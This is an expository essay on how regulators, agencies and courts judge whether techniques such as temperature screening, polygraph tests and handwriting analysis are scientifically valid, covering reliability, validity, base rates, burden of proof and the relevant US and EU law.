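# How regulators judge a technique scientifically invalid, and what that means for AI

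## What regulators decide when they call a technique invalid

Legislatures, agencies and courts often have to decide whether a technique works well enough for people to rely on it. Its makers or users claim, for example, that a polygraph can detect lies, that software can identify good employees from a recorded interview, or that an examiner can match a bullet to one gun. The public body then has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim well enough. All of these bodies are regulators in a broad sense, because their decisions limit how people may use the technique. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence (AI), where developers cite tests of a model's behaviour and studies of its internal computations as evidence that the model is safe.

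Official bodies rarely find a technique invalid outright, and more often find that nobody has shown it to be valid. They usually act on other grounds too, such as the harm a wrong result would do, the intrusion on privacy, or the weak position of the person tested.

### Four kinds of decision

Regulators can ban a particular use of a technique, as the European Union's AI Act does for systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, in workplaces and in education. The European Commission's *Recital 44* first cites scientific reasons for the ban: the systems have limited reliability and generalise poorly, and people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. It then cites the discrimination and intrusion that may follow, and the imbalance of power at work and in education. The Act exempts medical and safety uses. The ban also seems to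 leave out systems that infer intentions, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out, although the Act's definition of emotion recognition includes them.

Weak science alone can't easily explain these limits, since a system that cannot read emotions in an office won't be able to read them in a clinic either. Caso (2025), in *In the name of security (against science)*, objects that the EU doubts the science yet prohibits the technique only in narrow cases. This objection is fair if the ban is a judgment about the technique itself, but weaker if it is a judgment about a particular use, where poor evidence makes unfair treatment more likely and the person affected can't easily refuse.

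A court can exclude a technique's results from evidence. In US federal courts, *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023) requires the side offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. "Reliable" here roughly means trustworthy and includes much of what scientists call validity. Exclusion applies only in court, so police may still use the method to find suspects, and a company may still use it to screen staff, unless another rule prohibits it.

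Some regulators require proof before use or sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes medical device manufacturers responsible for providing "valid scientific evidence" that their devices are safe and effective. In its device rules, the FDA (2012) asks mainly for well-controlled studies to show effectiveness. It gives no weight to isolated case reports or unsubstantiated opinions offered in a device's favour, though it may use them to identify a device whose safety is questionable. The scheme has a large gap, however, because manufacturers can often show instead that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which usually takes no clinical data on safety and effectiveness (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*).

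Finally, a consumer protection agency can penalise a seller for an unsupported claim about a technique without restricting the technique itself. Under the usual rule, called substantiation, a seller must have adequate evidence for a claim when making it. A company that advertises an accuracy figure it has never tested breaks this rule even if the figure later turns out to be right. The product can stay on sale with a more modest description.

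### Reliability and validity

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many workplaces, airports and hospitals took people's temperature at the door to keep out anyone who might be infected. This check assumes both that the device measures temperature and that temperature shows who is infected. The two claims are easy to confuse, but Australia's National COVID-19 Health and Research Advisory Committee (NCHRAC) examined them separately in *Thermal scanning* (2020). The committee also asked a third question, whether the checks brought any health benefit once their drawbacks were taken into account.

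Reliability is how consistently a test gives the same result when someone repeats it or another person scores it. If two nurses take a visitor's temperature with an oral thermometer a few minutes apart and get the same reading, the thermometer is reliable. The contactless scanners common at entrances are less reliable. NCHRAC concluded that they "are not reliably accurate", partly because room temperature and the operator's distance from the visitor affect their readings.

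Validity is how far the evidence supports the meaning that someone gives to a result, for a stated use. Here even the oral thermometer runs into trouble. Across the reviews that NCHRAC collected, about 78 to 83% of COVID-19 patients had a fever, and only 51 to 59% of those aged 18 or under. Those figures count a fever at any time during the illness. On a given morning at a given door the share would be lower, since people can carry the virus for days before symptoms appear and can bring a fever down with medicine. Plenty of feverish people have some other illness. The two nurses can therefore agree to a tenth of a degree and both be wrong about whether the visitor is infected. A better thermometer would not help them. (The reverse does not hold: if readings jumped about at random, they could not support any conclusion about the visitor at all.)

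Whether the thermometer is valid therefore depends on what it is used for. The leading professional guidance on testing, *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, produced jointly by the American Educational Research Association and other professional bodies, makes this point in *Validity*, the opening chapter of its 2014 edition. The chapter rejects the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" as incorrect. Each interpretation of a score needs its own support. The FDA made a similar distinction in its advice on door checks. *Non-contact Temperature Assessment Devices During the COVID-19 Pandemic* accepted that the scientific literature supports using the devices to detect a raised temperature, but warned against relying on them alone to find people with COVID-19. The FDA had a better opinion of the scanners as thermometers than the Australian committee did, probably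 because it had in mind devices that staff set up and use as the instructions require.

Regulators and researchers often divide validity further, though the *Standards* treat it as a single concept supported by several types of evidence. Construct validity is whether a test measures the property that people say it measures. *Validity* describes two ways a test can fall short. It can miss part of the property, as the temperature check misses infection without fever, or it can respond to something else, such as a different illness. To judge either fault, someone first has to define the property. A hospital presumably wants to keep out people who can infect others, which is not the same as keeping out everyone who is infected, and NCHRAC noted that the studies it had found did not relate the timing of fever to the infectious period.

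External validity concerns whether a study's results hold for the people and conditions where the test will be used. Bwire and Paulo (2020), in *Coronavirus disease-2019*, cite a study of 138 COVID-19 patients in a Wuhan hospital, of whom 136 had a fever. Fever screening caught a far smaller share of infected passengers at Naha Airport in Okinawa, Japan, between May 2020 and March 2021, as Takayama, Xu and colleagues (2024) report in *Assessment of fever screening at airports in detecting domestic passengers*. Thermal cameras picked out 572 of 2,971,198 arriving passengers. Four refused a second measurement, and ten of the rest had a temperature of at least 37.5 °C. The prefecture knew of 122 infected people who had arrived over the same period, so the screening caught at most 8.2% of them. Unlike the Wuhan patients, who were ill enough to be in hospital, these passengers were well enough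 to fly. Results also vary by disease. In another study that Bwire and Paulo cite, fever screening at airports picked up 45% of imported dengue cases.

The Okinawa result is stated as "at most" because the researchers lacked complete ground truth, the independently known right answer against which a test is checked. For COVID-19, a laboratory test supplies it, but the ten feverish passengers were not legally required to take one, and Takayama and colleagues had no systematic record of their results. If none of the ten had the virus, the screening caught nobody. The 122 known cases are a minimum, since some infected visitors will have gone home without a test. Ground truth was incomplete even for a condition that a swab can detect, and it is much harder to get for lying, an emotion or someone's aptitude for a job. A study without it can show that a test is reliable, but not much else. Reviewers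 of forensic methods say that a method has foundational validity when suitable studies have found that it can, in principle, give accurate results at a known error rate.

### What a positive result means

Sellers tend to describe a test by a single accuracy figure. A person who has to act on a result needs something else, and four quantities are involved. In the case of the door check:

- Sensitivity (s) is the share of infected people whom the check flags.
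- The false positive rate (f) is the share of uninfected people whom it wrongly flags. Medical papers often give specificity instead, the share of uninfected people whom the test clears, and f is one minus that.
- The base rate (b) is the share of all the people tested who are infected.
- Predictive value is the share of flagged people who are infected.

The first three determine the last:

predictive value = s·b / (s·b + f·(1−b))

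The formula comes from counting people in the queue at the door. A share b of them are infected, and the check flags a share s of those, so s·b of the whole queue is both infected and flagged. The remaining 1−b are uninfected, and the check flags a share f of those, which adds f·(1−b). The formula divides the infected people who are flagged, s·b, by everyone who is flagged, s·b + f·(1−b). *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* derives the same expression from Bayes' theorem, the rule for working out how probable something is given new evidence.

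The reliability of a check's results depends heavily on the base rate. Correct flags can never exceed b, however good the sensitivity, and when infection is rare, wrong flags come to nearly f. If f is well above b, most of the people turned away are healthy. In 2003 Canada screened 1,172,986 air travellers for SARS, an earlier coronavirus disease, and flagged 2,889 of them. According to the *Review of the efficacy of infrared thermography for screening infectious diseases*, the screening found no cases. Negative results can also mislead. If hardly anyone in the queue is infected, nearly everyone the check lets through will be healthy, even if the check does nothing.

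This is why a maker can report sensitivity and false positive rate honestly and still give a buyer the wrong idea. Neither figure includes the base rate, which depends on who is tested and varies from place to place. Even professionals often make this mistake. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight medical problems with all the necessary figures and asked for the predictive value. Between 65% and 93% of participants got each problem wrong, and wrong answers still outweighed right ones when weighted by confidence. The sample was small and the marking strict, but older studies of physicians point the same way. There is no obvious reason to expect legislators or judges to do better.

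How low a predictive value is tolerable depends on what happens to the people the test flags. Many false alarms may be acceptable if a flagged visitor only has to take a laboratory test, but fewer are if the visitor loses a day's pay. Evidence about the test isn't enough to decide what is tolerable, which is one reason official decisions mix findings about accuracy with findings about harm.

### Burden of proof

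The burden of proof determines who has to bring the evidence, and therefore who loses when there isn't enough. (How much evidence is enough is a separate matter, called the standard of proof.) Suppose nobody had ever studied whether temperature checks find infected people. An airport would have to stop using the checks if it had to show that they work, but could carry on if passengers had to show that they don't. Where good studies exist, the burden rarely changes the outcome. But many disputed techniques have few good studies, or have them only for some other use, and then the burden may decide the case.

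The burden of proof falls on different parties in the four kinds of decision. A legislature has no formal rule, but a technique normally stays lawful until its critics persuade a majority to act, so in practice the critics carry the burden. Before a device goes on sale, the manufacturer carries it. In US federal courts, the side that offers the expert carries it. But *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), by the reporter to the committee that drafted the amendment, explains that some lower courts had treated defects in reliability as a question of how much weight the testimony deserved rather than whether to admit it. The amendment rejected that approach, under which a poorly tested method could reach the jury and the other side had to discredit it there.

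Responsibility for evidence can also be split. According to *Validity*, the developer of a test must supply evidence for the uses it intends, and a user who puts the test to another use must supply the evidence for that use. For example, a company that sells a thermometer for measuring temperature must show that it does so, while an airport that treats the reading as a sign of infection must show that the reading indicates infection.

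*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) argues that the burden of proof should fall on whichever institution relies on a conclusion about a person. Its main example is an employer whose software predicts how long applicants will stay in a job, and who reads a low score as a sign of poor diligence. A rejected applicant has no practical way to disprove a claim about a hidden trait, while the employer chose to make the claim and can pay for a study. This seems right, but a strict burden on a new technique can protect an old one that nobody has tested either, such as the manager's impression from an interview. Mukundan and colleagues accept this and say that human procedures need equivalent scrutiny, which existing regulations seldom require.

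Regulators also distinguish between insufficient evidence for a technique and evidence against it. If the evidence is insufficient, the institution should gather more, narrow the technique's use or hold off. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution should suspend its reliance on the technique and reconsider past decisions. Much official language describes the evidence as insufficient. In 1983, the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research office of the US Congress, reviewed polygraph screening of government employees and concluded that the available research "does not establish" its validity. This left open both whether the screening worked and whether the government should be allowed to use it in the meantime.

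## Polygraph tests

A polygraph records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. An examiner then compares the responses to different questions and infers whether the person lied. Examiners don't claim that the instrument itself detects lies, and most of the dispute over validity concerns their inference. Validity may differ between kinds of test, because examiners choose their questions differently for different purposes.

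### How examiners reach a verdict

Most of the research concerns the control question technique, which investigators commonly use after a particular crime. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a National Research Council committee of scientists, describes the technique roughly as follows.

Suppose money has disappeared from a shop's safe. The examiner interviews a suspect, goes over the questions and tries to persuade the suspect that the instrument will reveal any lie, sometimes with a rigged demonstration. The examiner then attaches the sensors and asks yes-or-no questions. Some are relevant questions about the missing money. Others are control questions about common misdeeds, such as whether the suspect has ever stolen anything from an employer. Most people have something to hide here, so the examiner expects even an innocent suspect to be uneasy about saying no.

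An innocent suspect should react more strongly to the control questions, since questions about the missing money pose no threat, while a guilty suspect should react more strongly to the relevant ones. The examiner compares the responses, often with a standard scoring protocol, and judges the suspect deceptive or truthful, or calls the result inconclusive. If the chart suggests deception, the examiner usually raises it with the suspect at once, so the test easily turns into an interrogation.

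The test's weak point is its assumption about innocent people. Someone who knows the police suspect them may find the question about the safe far more frightening than one about stolen stationery, and fear of a false accusation can produce the same chart as fear of exposure. Guilty people can also try to distort the comparison in their favour, because physical or mental effort can alter everything the instrument records. An examiner would need evidence that deception, and little else, produces the pattern before trusting the test with new kinds of people. This is called construct validity, and the National Research Council found no serious effort to establish it.

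Screening job applicants and employees is harder still. No particular event is under investigation, so the examiner has to ask general questions, such as whether an employee has ever revealed secrets to an unauthorised person. An employee who once carried a classified report down the corridor without wrapping it properly may not know whether the honest answer is yes. Some agencies have screened people with an older format, the relevant-irrelevant technique, which compares responses to the relevant questions with responses to neutral ones, such as what day it is.

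### Polygraph evidence in court

US courts considered deception tests before the modern polygraph was in general use. James Frye appealed his murder conviction because the trial judge had refused to hear expert testimony from the psychologist William Moulton Marston, who had given him a deception test based only on systolic blood pressure. The judge had also refused to let Marston repeat the test in front of the jury. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld both refusals. It held that a scientific principle must be "sufficiently established to have gained general acceptance in the particular field" before an expert can draw conclusions from it in court. The court found that the blood pressure test had not yet gained that acceptance among physiologists and psychologists.

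The opinion has only 669 words, according to *On Evidence*, a history of the case, and doesn't discuss any particular experiment. The court ruled against the party offering the test because the relevant scientists did not think it worked. It did not decide that question itself. This approach spares judges from assessing research they may not understand, but it makes the result depend heavily on which field they consider relevant. If the court had asked professional examiners, as a later court might have done with the polygraph, it could easily have got the opposite answer.

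"General acceptance" remained the dominant rule for about seventy years, until the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision told federal judges to assess reliability themselves. Several states still use the older rule. *The Limits of the Polygraph*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by people who worked on the National Research Council's study, explains that most courts have kept polygraph results out under either rule. New Mexico leaves the decision to the trial judge. Some other jurisdictions admit the results if both sides agree before the test, on the theory that examinees will take it more seriously and the parties will choose a more impartial examiner. No research supports that theory, and the agreement can't make the test more accurate.

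In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that excluded all polygraph evidence from military courts. A serviceman had argued that the rule violated his right to present a defence. The Court said that such rules are constitutional unless they are arbitrary or disproportionate to their purpose, and that keeping unreliable evidence from a jury is a legitimate purpose. It noted that "the scientific community remains extremely polarized" about the technique.

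The government could therefore keep the ban without proving that polygraphs fail. It needed only a reasonable basis for doubting them, and scientific disagreement was enough. This position was awkward because the government's own agencies were using polygraphs to decide whom to trust with secrets.

### The 1983 review

The most thorough early review of the evidence was *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). A House committee requested the review in February 1983. It covered only the test's validity, not privacy, ethics or usefulness. In March President Reagan authorised federal agencies to require polygraph tests when investigating leaks of classified information, and to penalise employees who refused. By October the administration also wanted to allow routine screening of staff with access to highly classified material. OTA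 reported that federal agencies had carried out about 23,000 tests in 1982, more than three times as many as in 1973. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, accounted for almost half of the 1982 tests.

It found 10 field studies, based on real cases, and 14 laboratory studies, usually of staged crimes, that met minimum scientific standards. All used the control question technique to investigate specific incidents. OTA reported these averages, with the lowest and highest results in brackets:

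| | Field studies | Laboratory studies |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty people correctly identified | 86.3% (70.6–98.6) | 63.7% (35.4–100) |
| Innocent people correctly identified | 76% (12.5–94.1) | 57.9% (32–91) |
| Innocent people judged deceptive | 19.1% (0–75) | 14.1% (2–50.7) |
| Guilty people judged truthful | 10.2% (0–29.4) | 10.4% (0–28.7) |

The field studies report much higher accuracy than the laboratory studies, mostly because fewer of their tests were inconclusive. OTA did not count inconclusive results as correct, since the examiner had not identified the person as either guilty or innocent. The averages imply that about 25% of laboratory tests were inconclusive, compared with about 5% of field tests. Among tests that ended in a verdict, examiners correctly classified roughly 86% of guilty people in the laboratory and 89% in the field, and about 80% of innocent people in both. These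 figures are rough because they combine averages from studies of different sizes, but they show how much a single accuracy figure depends on how researchers count inconclusive results.

The ranges of error rates matter more than the averages. In one field study, examiners wrongly judged three-quarters of the innocent people deceptive, and in another they misjudged none. OTA concluded that the technique detected deception in criminal investigations better than chance, but that error rates could be significant and no single figure could represent its overall validity. It also declined to generalize results from one questioning technique or use to another. For example, evidence about theft suspects did not show that the test worked on people applying for a security clearance.

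Very little evidence supported polygraph screening. The NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) cited three studies in its favor. A 1975 study found that different examiners read the same charts in similar ways, which is evidence of reliability but not of validity. In a 1981 study, examiners correctly detected 75% of deceptive responses, but the subjects were students and the questions were unrelated to national security. A 1980 survey ranked the polygraph as the most productive method of background investigation, without independently checking the cases it counted as resolved. The CIA said it also had classified research, but OTA did not review it, so that research could not support a public finding either way.

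OTA then calculated how the test would perform if it were much more accurate than the evidence suggested. In its example, an agency screens 1,000 people, 50 of whom are guilty, and the test is right about 95% of the guilty and 95% of the innocent. It flags 95% of the 50 guilty people and 5% of the 950 innocent ones, which is about 47 of each, so its predictive value is 50%. If accuracy falls to 90%, the predictive value falls to about a third.

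Spies and leakers are probably much rarer than one in twenty. With one guilty person among 1,000 employees, a test that is 95% accurate flags that person and about 50 innocent colleagues, so a flagged employee has about a 2% chance of being guilty. Even a test that is 99% accurate flags about ten innocent people for every guilty one. The NSA replied that in practice it had very few false positives and never relied on the test alone. OTA acknowledged that its examples were hypothetical and that other checks might correct some of the errors.

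### The Employee Polygraph Protection Act

Five years later, Congress passed the *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, which mainly restricts private employers. They generally may not require, request or suggest that an employee or applicant take a lie detector test. They also may not use the results of a test or punish someone for refusing one. The ban covers voice stress analysers and similar devices, but not handwriting tests. The Act set a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and allowed workers to sue for reinstatement and lost pay. It left stricter state laws, such as that of Massachusetts, in force.

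The Act has broad exemptions. It does not apply to federal, state or local governments as employers, and the federal government may also test many contractors in intelligence and defence work. Security firms may test applicants for jobs guarding, for example, power stations, water supplies or cash. Companies that make or distribute controlled drugs may test applicants who would have direct access to them. Any other private employer may request a test while investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, if the employee had access to the property and the employer reasonably suspects the employee was involved. The employer must explain the basis for its suspicion in writing before the test.

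People who take these private-sector tests can stop at any time, and the examiner may not ask about religion, politics, sexual behaviour or union membership. An employer may not dismiss or reject someone because of the test result alone. In a theft investigation this rule gives limited protection, because the employee's access and the employer's suspicion, which justified the test, can also serve as the additional evidence needed for a dismissal.

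The National Research Council attributes the Act largely to doubts about the validity of screening, and a senator who had co-sponsored an earlier bill quoted OTA's conclusion when arguing for a ban. But the Act contains no finding about accuracy, and its exemptions only partly match the evidence. It lets employers test theft suspects, which fits OTA's conclusion that the technique does better than chance in such cases. It also lets them screen applicants for jobs as guards or with pharmacy suppliers, although OTA had found hardly any research on pre-employment screening and none suggesting that it works better for those jobs.

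The exemption for government is even harder to justify scientifically. OTA had written its review to help Congress judge the government's own plans for the polygraph, yet Congress did not restrict government screening. Politics probably explains the exemption better than science does. The House passed its bill by 254 votes to 158, and the Senate later passed its own by 69 to 27. A few days after the Senate vote, the CIA's internal memorandum *Senate Passage of Polygraph Legislation* (1988) recorded that congressional staff had assured the agency that any remaining concerns about its exemptions could be dealt with when the two houses reconciled their bills. Congress apparently considered the weak evidence reason enough to protect workers from private employers, but not to overrule agencies that considered the test essential to security.

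### The 2003 study

The Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, began giving its staff polygraph tests in 1999, amid suspicions that China had stolen weapons secrets. Government screening then came under scrutiny again, and at Congress's request, the department asked the National Research Council to review the science.

The National Research Council committee found 57 studies good enough to estimate accuracy from. All of them concerned specific incidents, and only four even simulated screening. The committee compared them using an accuracy index that doesn't depend on the base rate or on how readily an examiner fails people. The index can be read as the probability that a randomly chosen liar will look more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.86 for 52 sets of laboratory results and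 0.89 for seven sets of field results. At settings that failed about 10% of truthful people, the share of liars caught ranged from 43% to 100% across studies.

The committee thought that the true figure for everyday use was lower than both of these medians, for different reasons in each case.

In laboratory studies, researchers decide who is guilty, so they know the correct answer for every subject. They also avoid most of the difficulties of real cases. Skilled examiners use well-maintained equipment under uniform conditions, and the subjects, often students, have just committed a simple staged crime that they remember clearly. Polygraph examiners object that these studies understate accuracy because real suspects have more to lose and so react more strongly when they lie. This is plausible, but innocent suspects also have more to lose, and their fear may look like guilt. The committee found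 no good evidence that higher stakes improve the test overall. It also noted that medical diagnostic tests seldom perform as well in general use as in their first trials.

Field studies test real suspects, but it is hard to establish who was guilty. Researchers often have to rely on confessions, and the test itself influences who confesses. When a guilty suspect fails, the examiner presses for a confession and may get one, which confirms the result. When a guilty suspect passes, the questioning usually stops, nobody confesses, and the examiner's mistake may never enter the study. A mistake can also go unrecorded when an innocent suspect fails and the real culprit is never found. Examiners in the field have usually seen the case file, so their verdicts may reflect other evidence as well as the chart. The agreement between the laboratory and field medians is therefore less reassuring than it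 looks, because both sets of studies overestimate accuracy, by an amount the committee could not determine.

The few screening studies had flaws of their own. In one, the Defense Department's polygraph institute studied the test that the Energy Department used and found an accuracy index of 0.90. But examiners who wrongly judged a truthful person deceptive learned of the mistake and could look for another explanation of the reaction. If they found one, the researchers could drop that person from the study. There was no similar search among the people correctly judged deceptive, so the procedure removed only errors. The committee discussed only one study of real screening, which covered 769 tests on applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport. Its results corresponded to an index of 0.81, but the study fell short of the committee's minimum standards.

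Several studies also found that examiners could identify deceptive people better than chance but could not tell which of their answers were lies. An examiner may therefore follow up on the wrong question, hear a confession to something trivial and clear a spy to return to work.

The committee's best-known calculation assumes an index of 0.90, which is more than it thought polygraph tests could achieve in practice. An agency tests 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are spies. It can score the charts suspiciously, so as to catch most of the spies, or in a friendly way, so as to spare the innocent. The National Research Council gave these expected results:

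| Scoring mode | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Friendly | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

Suspicious scoring leaves 1,606 people to investigate, about 199 of every 200 of them innocent. Friendly scoring leaves only 41, but 8 of the 10 spies keep their clearances and have a passed test on file. The test is equally good in both cases. Only the threshold for failing differs, and no threshold avoids this trade-off.

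The percentage of correct results can also be misleading. The friendly mode classifies 99.5% of employees correctly, but an agency that gave no test and trusted everyone would classify 99.9% correctly.

The same test looks far more useful when half the people tested are guilty, as may be true of criminal suspects. With 10,000 suspects and suspicious scoring, 4,000 guilty people and 800 innocent people fail, so five out of six who fail are guilty. That may be good enough to direct an investigation, but it would leave reasonable doubt in a trial. The committee concluded that the test was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in employee screening, whereas OTA had mostly reported a lack of evidence.

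### Validity and utility

Agencies have rarely defended polygraph screening on accuracy alone. The NSA told the Office of Technology Assessment that, unlike criminal investigators, it did not classify people as truthful or deceptive. It mainly wanted the information employees disclosed in interviews before and after the test. The Defense Department has made a similar case, reporting that polygraph examinations drew significant information from people whom security staff had already interviewed and investigated. In most of these cases, people disclosed the information in discussion with the examiner.

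The National Research Council accepted that this could be a real benefit, but called it utility to distinguish it from validity. A test has validity if the charts reveal deception, and utility if it leads people to confess, deters them from spying or discourages bad applicants, which it can do as long as people believe it works. In one experiment, researchers gave students improper advance information about a classroom test and later asked whether they had received any. Only 1 of 20 admitted it under ordinary questioning, compared with 13 of another 20 whom the researchers connected to a machine that did nothing but that they described as a lie detector.

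Confessions in polygraph sessions are poor evidence that the polygraph detects lies. Many people confess in the interview before the test, when the polygraph has not yet recorded anything. The committee found no evidence that people confess more readily when the polygraph is real than when it is fake. An agency that values the test for the confessions it produces has a reason to conduct convincing interrogations, but these might not need a working polygraph.

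Of the first 2,000 employees the Energy Department screened by polygraph, 85 had reactions that called for further testing. All 85 then admitted to minor lapses, such as "pillow talk", and the department cleared them. Some officials took this as proof that the test was highly accurate. But the department had said it was looking for serious breaches, and by that standard all 85 were false positives, unless one of them was hiding something worse. If minor lapses do count, the test must have missed a great many among the employees who passed, because officials had repeatedly told the committee that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed at least one. The department could report perfect accuracy only by counting minor lapses for the 85 but not for the employees who passed.

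Deterrence is harder to assess because nobody can count the spies who never applied. The committee heard that the Soviet handlers of John Walker, a US Navy officer who pleaded guilty to spying in 1985, told him to avoid any promotion that would require a polygraph test. This suggests that the test worried them and kept Walker out of some posts, although he still spied in the posts he had. Deterrence also depends on the test's reputation, and the committee expected evidence against the test's validity to eventually weaken the deterrent.

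Professional examiners defend the test's validity. The American Polygraph Association's journal published a list of 80 studies, *The Validity and Reliability of Polygraph Testing* (1997), in which 12 field studies had an average accuracy of 98%. This matches the highest average among the six earlier reviews that OTA examined, which ranged from 64% to 98%. However, mistakes missing from the data distort accuracy estimates most in field studies. According to *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2007), supporters concede that most of the research concerns specific events, but argue that the body responds in the same way during screening, so accuracy should not fall much. Even if they are right, guilty people make up a smaller share of those tested in screening, and OTA's example shows how little a 95% accurate test can do when guilt is rare.

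The agencies' most reasonable argument is that a failed test starts an investigation but never decides a case. The committee recommended this approach for any agency that kept screening. Doctors use imperfect screening tests in the same way, but they normally have a more accurate test to follow up a positive result. An agency with 1,606 suspects and no such test has to investigate them all by ordinary means or leave innocent people under suspicion. Following up failed tests also doesn't catch spies who pass. The committee was especially worried about this because officials who trust the polygraph too much may relax other precautions. It found essentially no evidence that the polygraph adds to what an agency can learn from its other methods.

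### The Energy Department and leak inquiries

The Energy Department was slow to act on these findings, partly because Congress had pushed in the opposite direction. In March 1999 the department began testing about 800 people in high-risk programmes. Cumming recounts that Congress made the tests mandatory that autumn and extended them to about 13,000 employees. The energy secretary, Bill Richardson, said 800 was enough. Congress responded by adding more employees in 2000, then in 2001 told the department to design a new programme that took account of the scientific review. Members of Congress criticised the department's first attempt.

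In October 2006 the department stopped screening applicants and employees without a specific cause. It had said that it tested for deterrence, early warning of leaks and faster clearances, and it did not give up these aims entirely. The new rule lists five causes for a test. Some are specific, such as a suspicious foreign connection or an incident under investigation, but the list also includes random selection for a counterintelligence evaluation and a requirement by another agency. An employee chosen at random is no more likely to be a spy than any other, so for that group the new policy reduced the number of tests without making a failed test more informative.

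In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) gave employees polygraph tests to find the sources of leaks, and the Defense Department announced a leak inquiry that could include polygraph tests. The 1988 Act does not protect these employees, because it exempts the government. A leak inquiry has an advantage over routine screening because the examiner can ask about a particular disclosure. OTA thought that evidence from criminal cases gave some support to such tests if investigators had already narrowed the suspects to a few people, though its review found no research on leak inquiries. It also warned that penalties for refusing the test could make results less valid, since the test is supposed to depend on willing cooperation.

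The FBI's rules in 1980 prohibited "dragnet-type screening" of large numbers of suspects, and a calculation shows why. Suppose one person in an office of 50 has leaked a document, and the test performs as well as the average in OTA's field studies. It will probably catch the leaker, but it will also flag about nine innocent colleagues, and the examiner won't be able to tell from the charts which of the ten is guilty.

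## Handwriting analysis and the duty to validate hiring tests

The 1988 Act that kept lie detectors out of most private hiring does not cover handwriting analysis or written honesty tests. Handwriting analysis has weaker evidence behind it than the polygraph, yet no regulator seems to have banned it by name. US law restricts it, if at all, through the general rule that an employer whose hiring test puts one race or sex at a disadvantage has to show that the test is related to the job. In 2026 the federal government began to withdraw the guidelines that explain how to show this.

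### What graphologists claim

Graphologists infer personality from the form of a person's handwriting. Some link single features to single traits, reading small writing as a sign of modesty and large writing as a sign of egotism. The British Columbia Civil Liberties Association (BCCLA) reports in *The use of graphology as a tool for employee hiring and evaluation* that people whose lines slant upwards are considered upbeat. Other graphologists judge the overall impression of the page. Graphologists working for employers look for qualities such as determination, sales drive and honesty.

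Nobody knows how many employers have relied on handwriting analysis. King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, cite two estimates from the early 1990s of the share of organisations using graphology in France, where the practice was most common. One was 38% and the other was 93%. Estimates for the United States rose from 500 organisations in 1970 to 3,000 in 1977.

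Graphologists agree fairly well when they measure handwriting. Researchers express agreement between two judges as a correlation, which is 0 if their ratings are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together exactly. King and Koehler report an average of 0.85 for features such as slant and 0.60 for vaguer ones such as rhythm. When graphologists interpreted the features, their agreement fell to 0.42, compared with 0.30 for people with no training.

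### What controlled studies found

Validity is harder to study, because a writing sample has content as well as handwriting. In many studies the sample was a short autobiography, and anyone who reads one learns something about the writer's education, experience and command of language. A graphologist could predict performance from these facts while sincerely believing that the prediction came from the slant of the letters.

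The main meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies, dealt with this problem by including a control group. Neter and Ben-Shakhar (1989), in *The predictive validity of graphological inferences*, found 17 studies of graphology in personnel selection, in which 63 graphologists and 51 non-graphologists had judged 1,223 scripts. The non-graphologists, some of them psychologists, showed how well someone could do from the content alone. For scripts with informative content, the correlations between the graphologists' judgments and a general measure of performance were between 0.153 and 0.177. The range across all the judges was 0.136 to 0.206, and psychologists who knew no graphology did better than the graphologists on every dimension. In the few cases where the text contained no information about the writer, the graphologists' correlations were near zero.

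Even a correlation of 0.17 is of little use to an employer. If ratings and performance both follow a bell curve, about 55% of the people whom the graphologist puts in the top half will be top-half performers, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The psychologists' results suggest that the extra five points come from reading the text.

Ben-Shakhar, Bar-Hillel and colleagues had already tested that explanation in *Can Graphology Predict Occupational Success?* (1986). Graphologists and a clinical psychologist rated bank employees from handwritten biographies. Both the graphologists' and the psychologist's ratings typically had correlations of between 0.2 and 0.3 with those of the employees' supervisors. The researchers then extracted facts such as education from the texts and combined them in a simple formula, which predicted the supervisors' ratings better than any of the human judges did. In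 a second study, 40 successful professionals wrote out the same material, and graphologists had to match each writer to one of eight professions. They did not do significantly better than chance.

Few of these studies used neutral scripts, so a small real effect remains possible. King and Koehler cite a review of more than 200 studies that put the correlation between neutral scripts and personality at 0.12, though they suspect that poor studies inflated it. They add that handwriting partly reveals a person's sex and social class, which might explain a weak link with personality. Tests of graphologists' specific claims have given them little support. *The Validity of Handwriting Elements* (1997) compared the handwriting of 49 students with their scores on a personality questionnaire and checked 119 links that graphologists would predict. Six were statistically significant in the expected direction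 and five in the opposite direction.

Employers may keep believing in graphology because its claims sound right. King and Koehler gave people who knew nothing about graphology 40 handwriting samples, each randomly paired with an invented personality profile, and asked which features went with which traits. Participants still saw the links that graphologists claim. In a second experiment, the researchers built in near-perfect correlations, some of which contradicted graphologists' claims, but participants' judgments still leaned towards those claims. The words used to describe handwriting seem to cause this, since "large" writing sounds egotistical and a "regular" rhythm sounds reliable. A personnel manager's good experience with a graphologist is therefore weak evidence that graphology works, particularly since the manager never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed.

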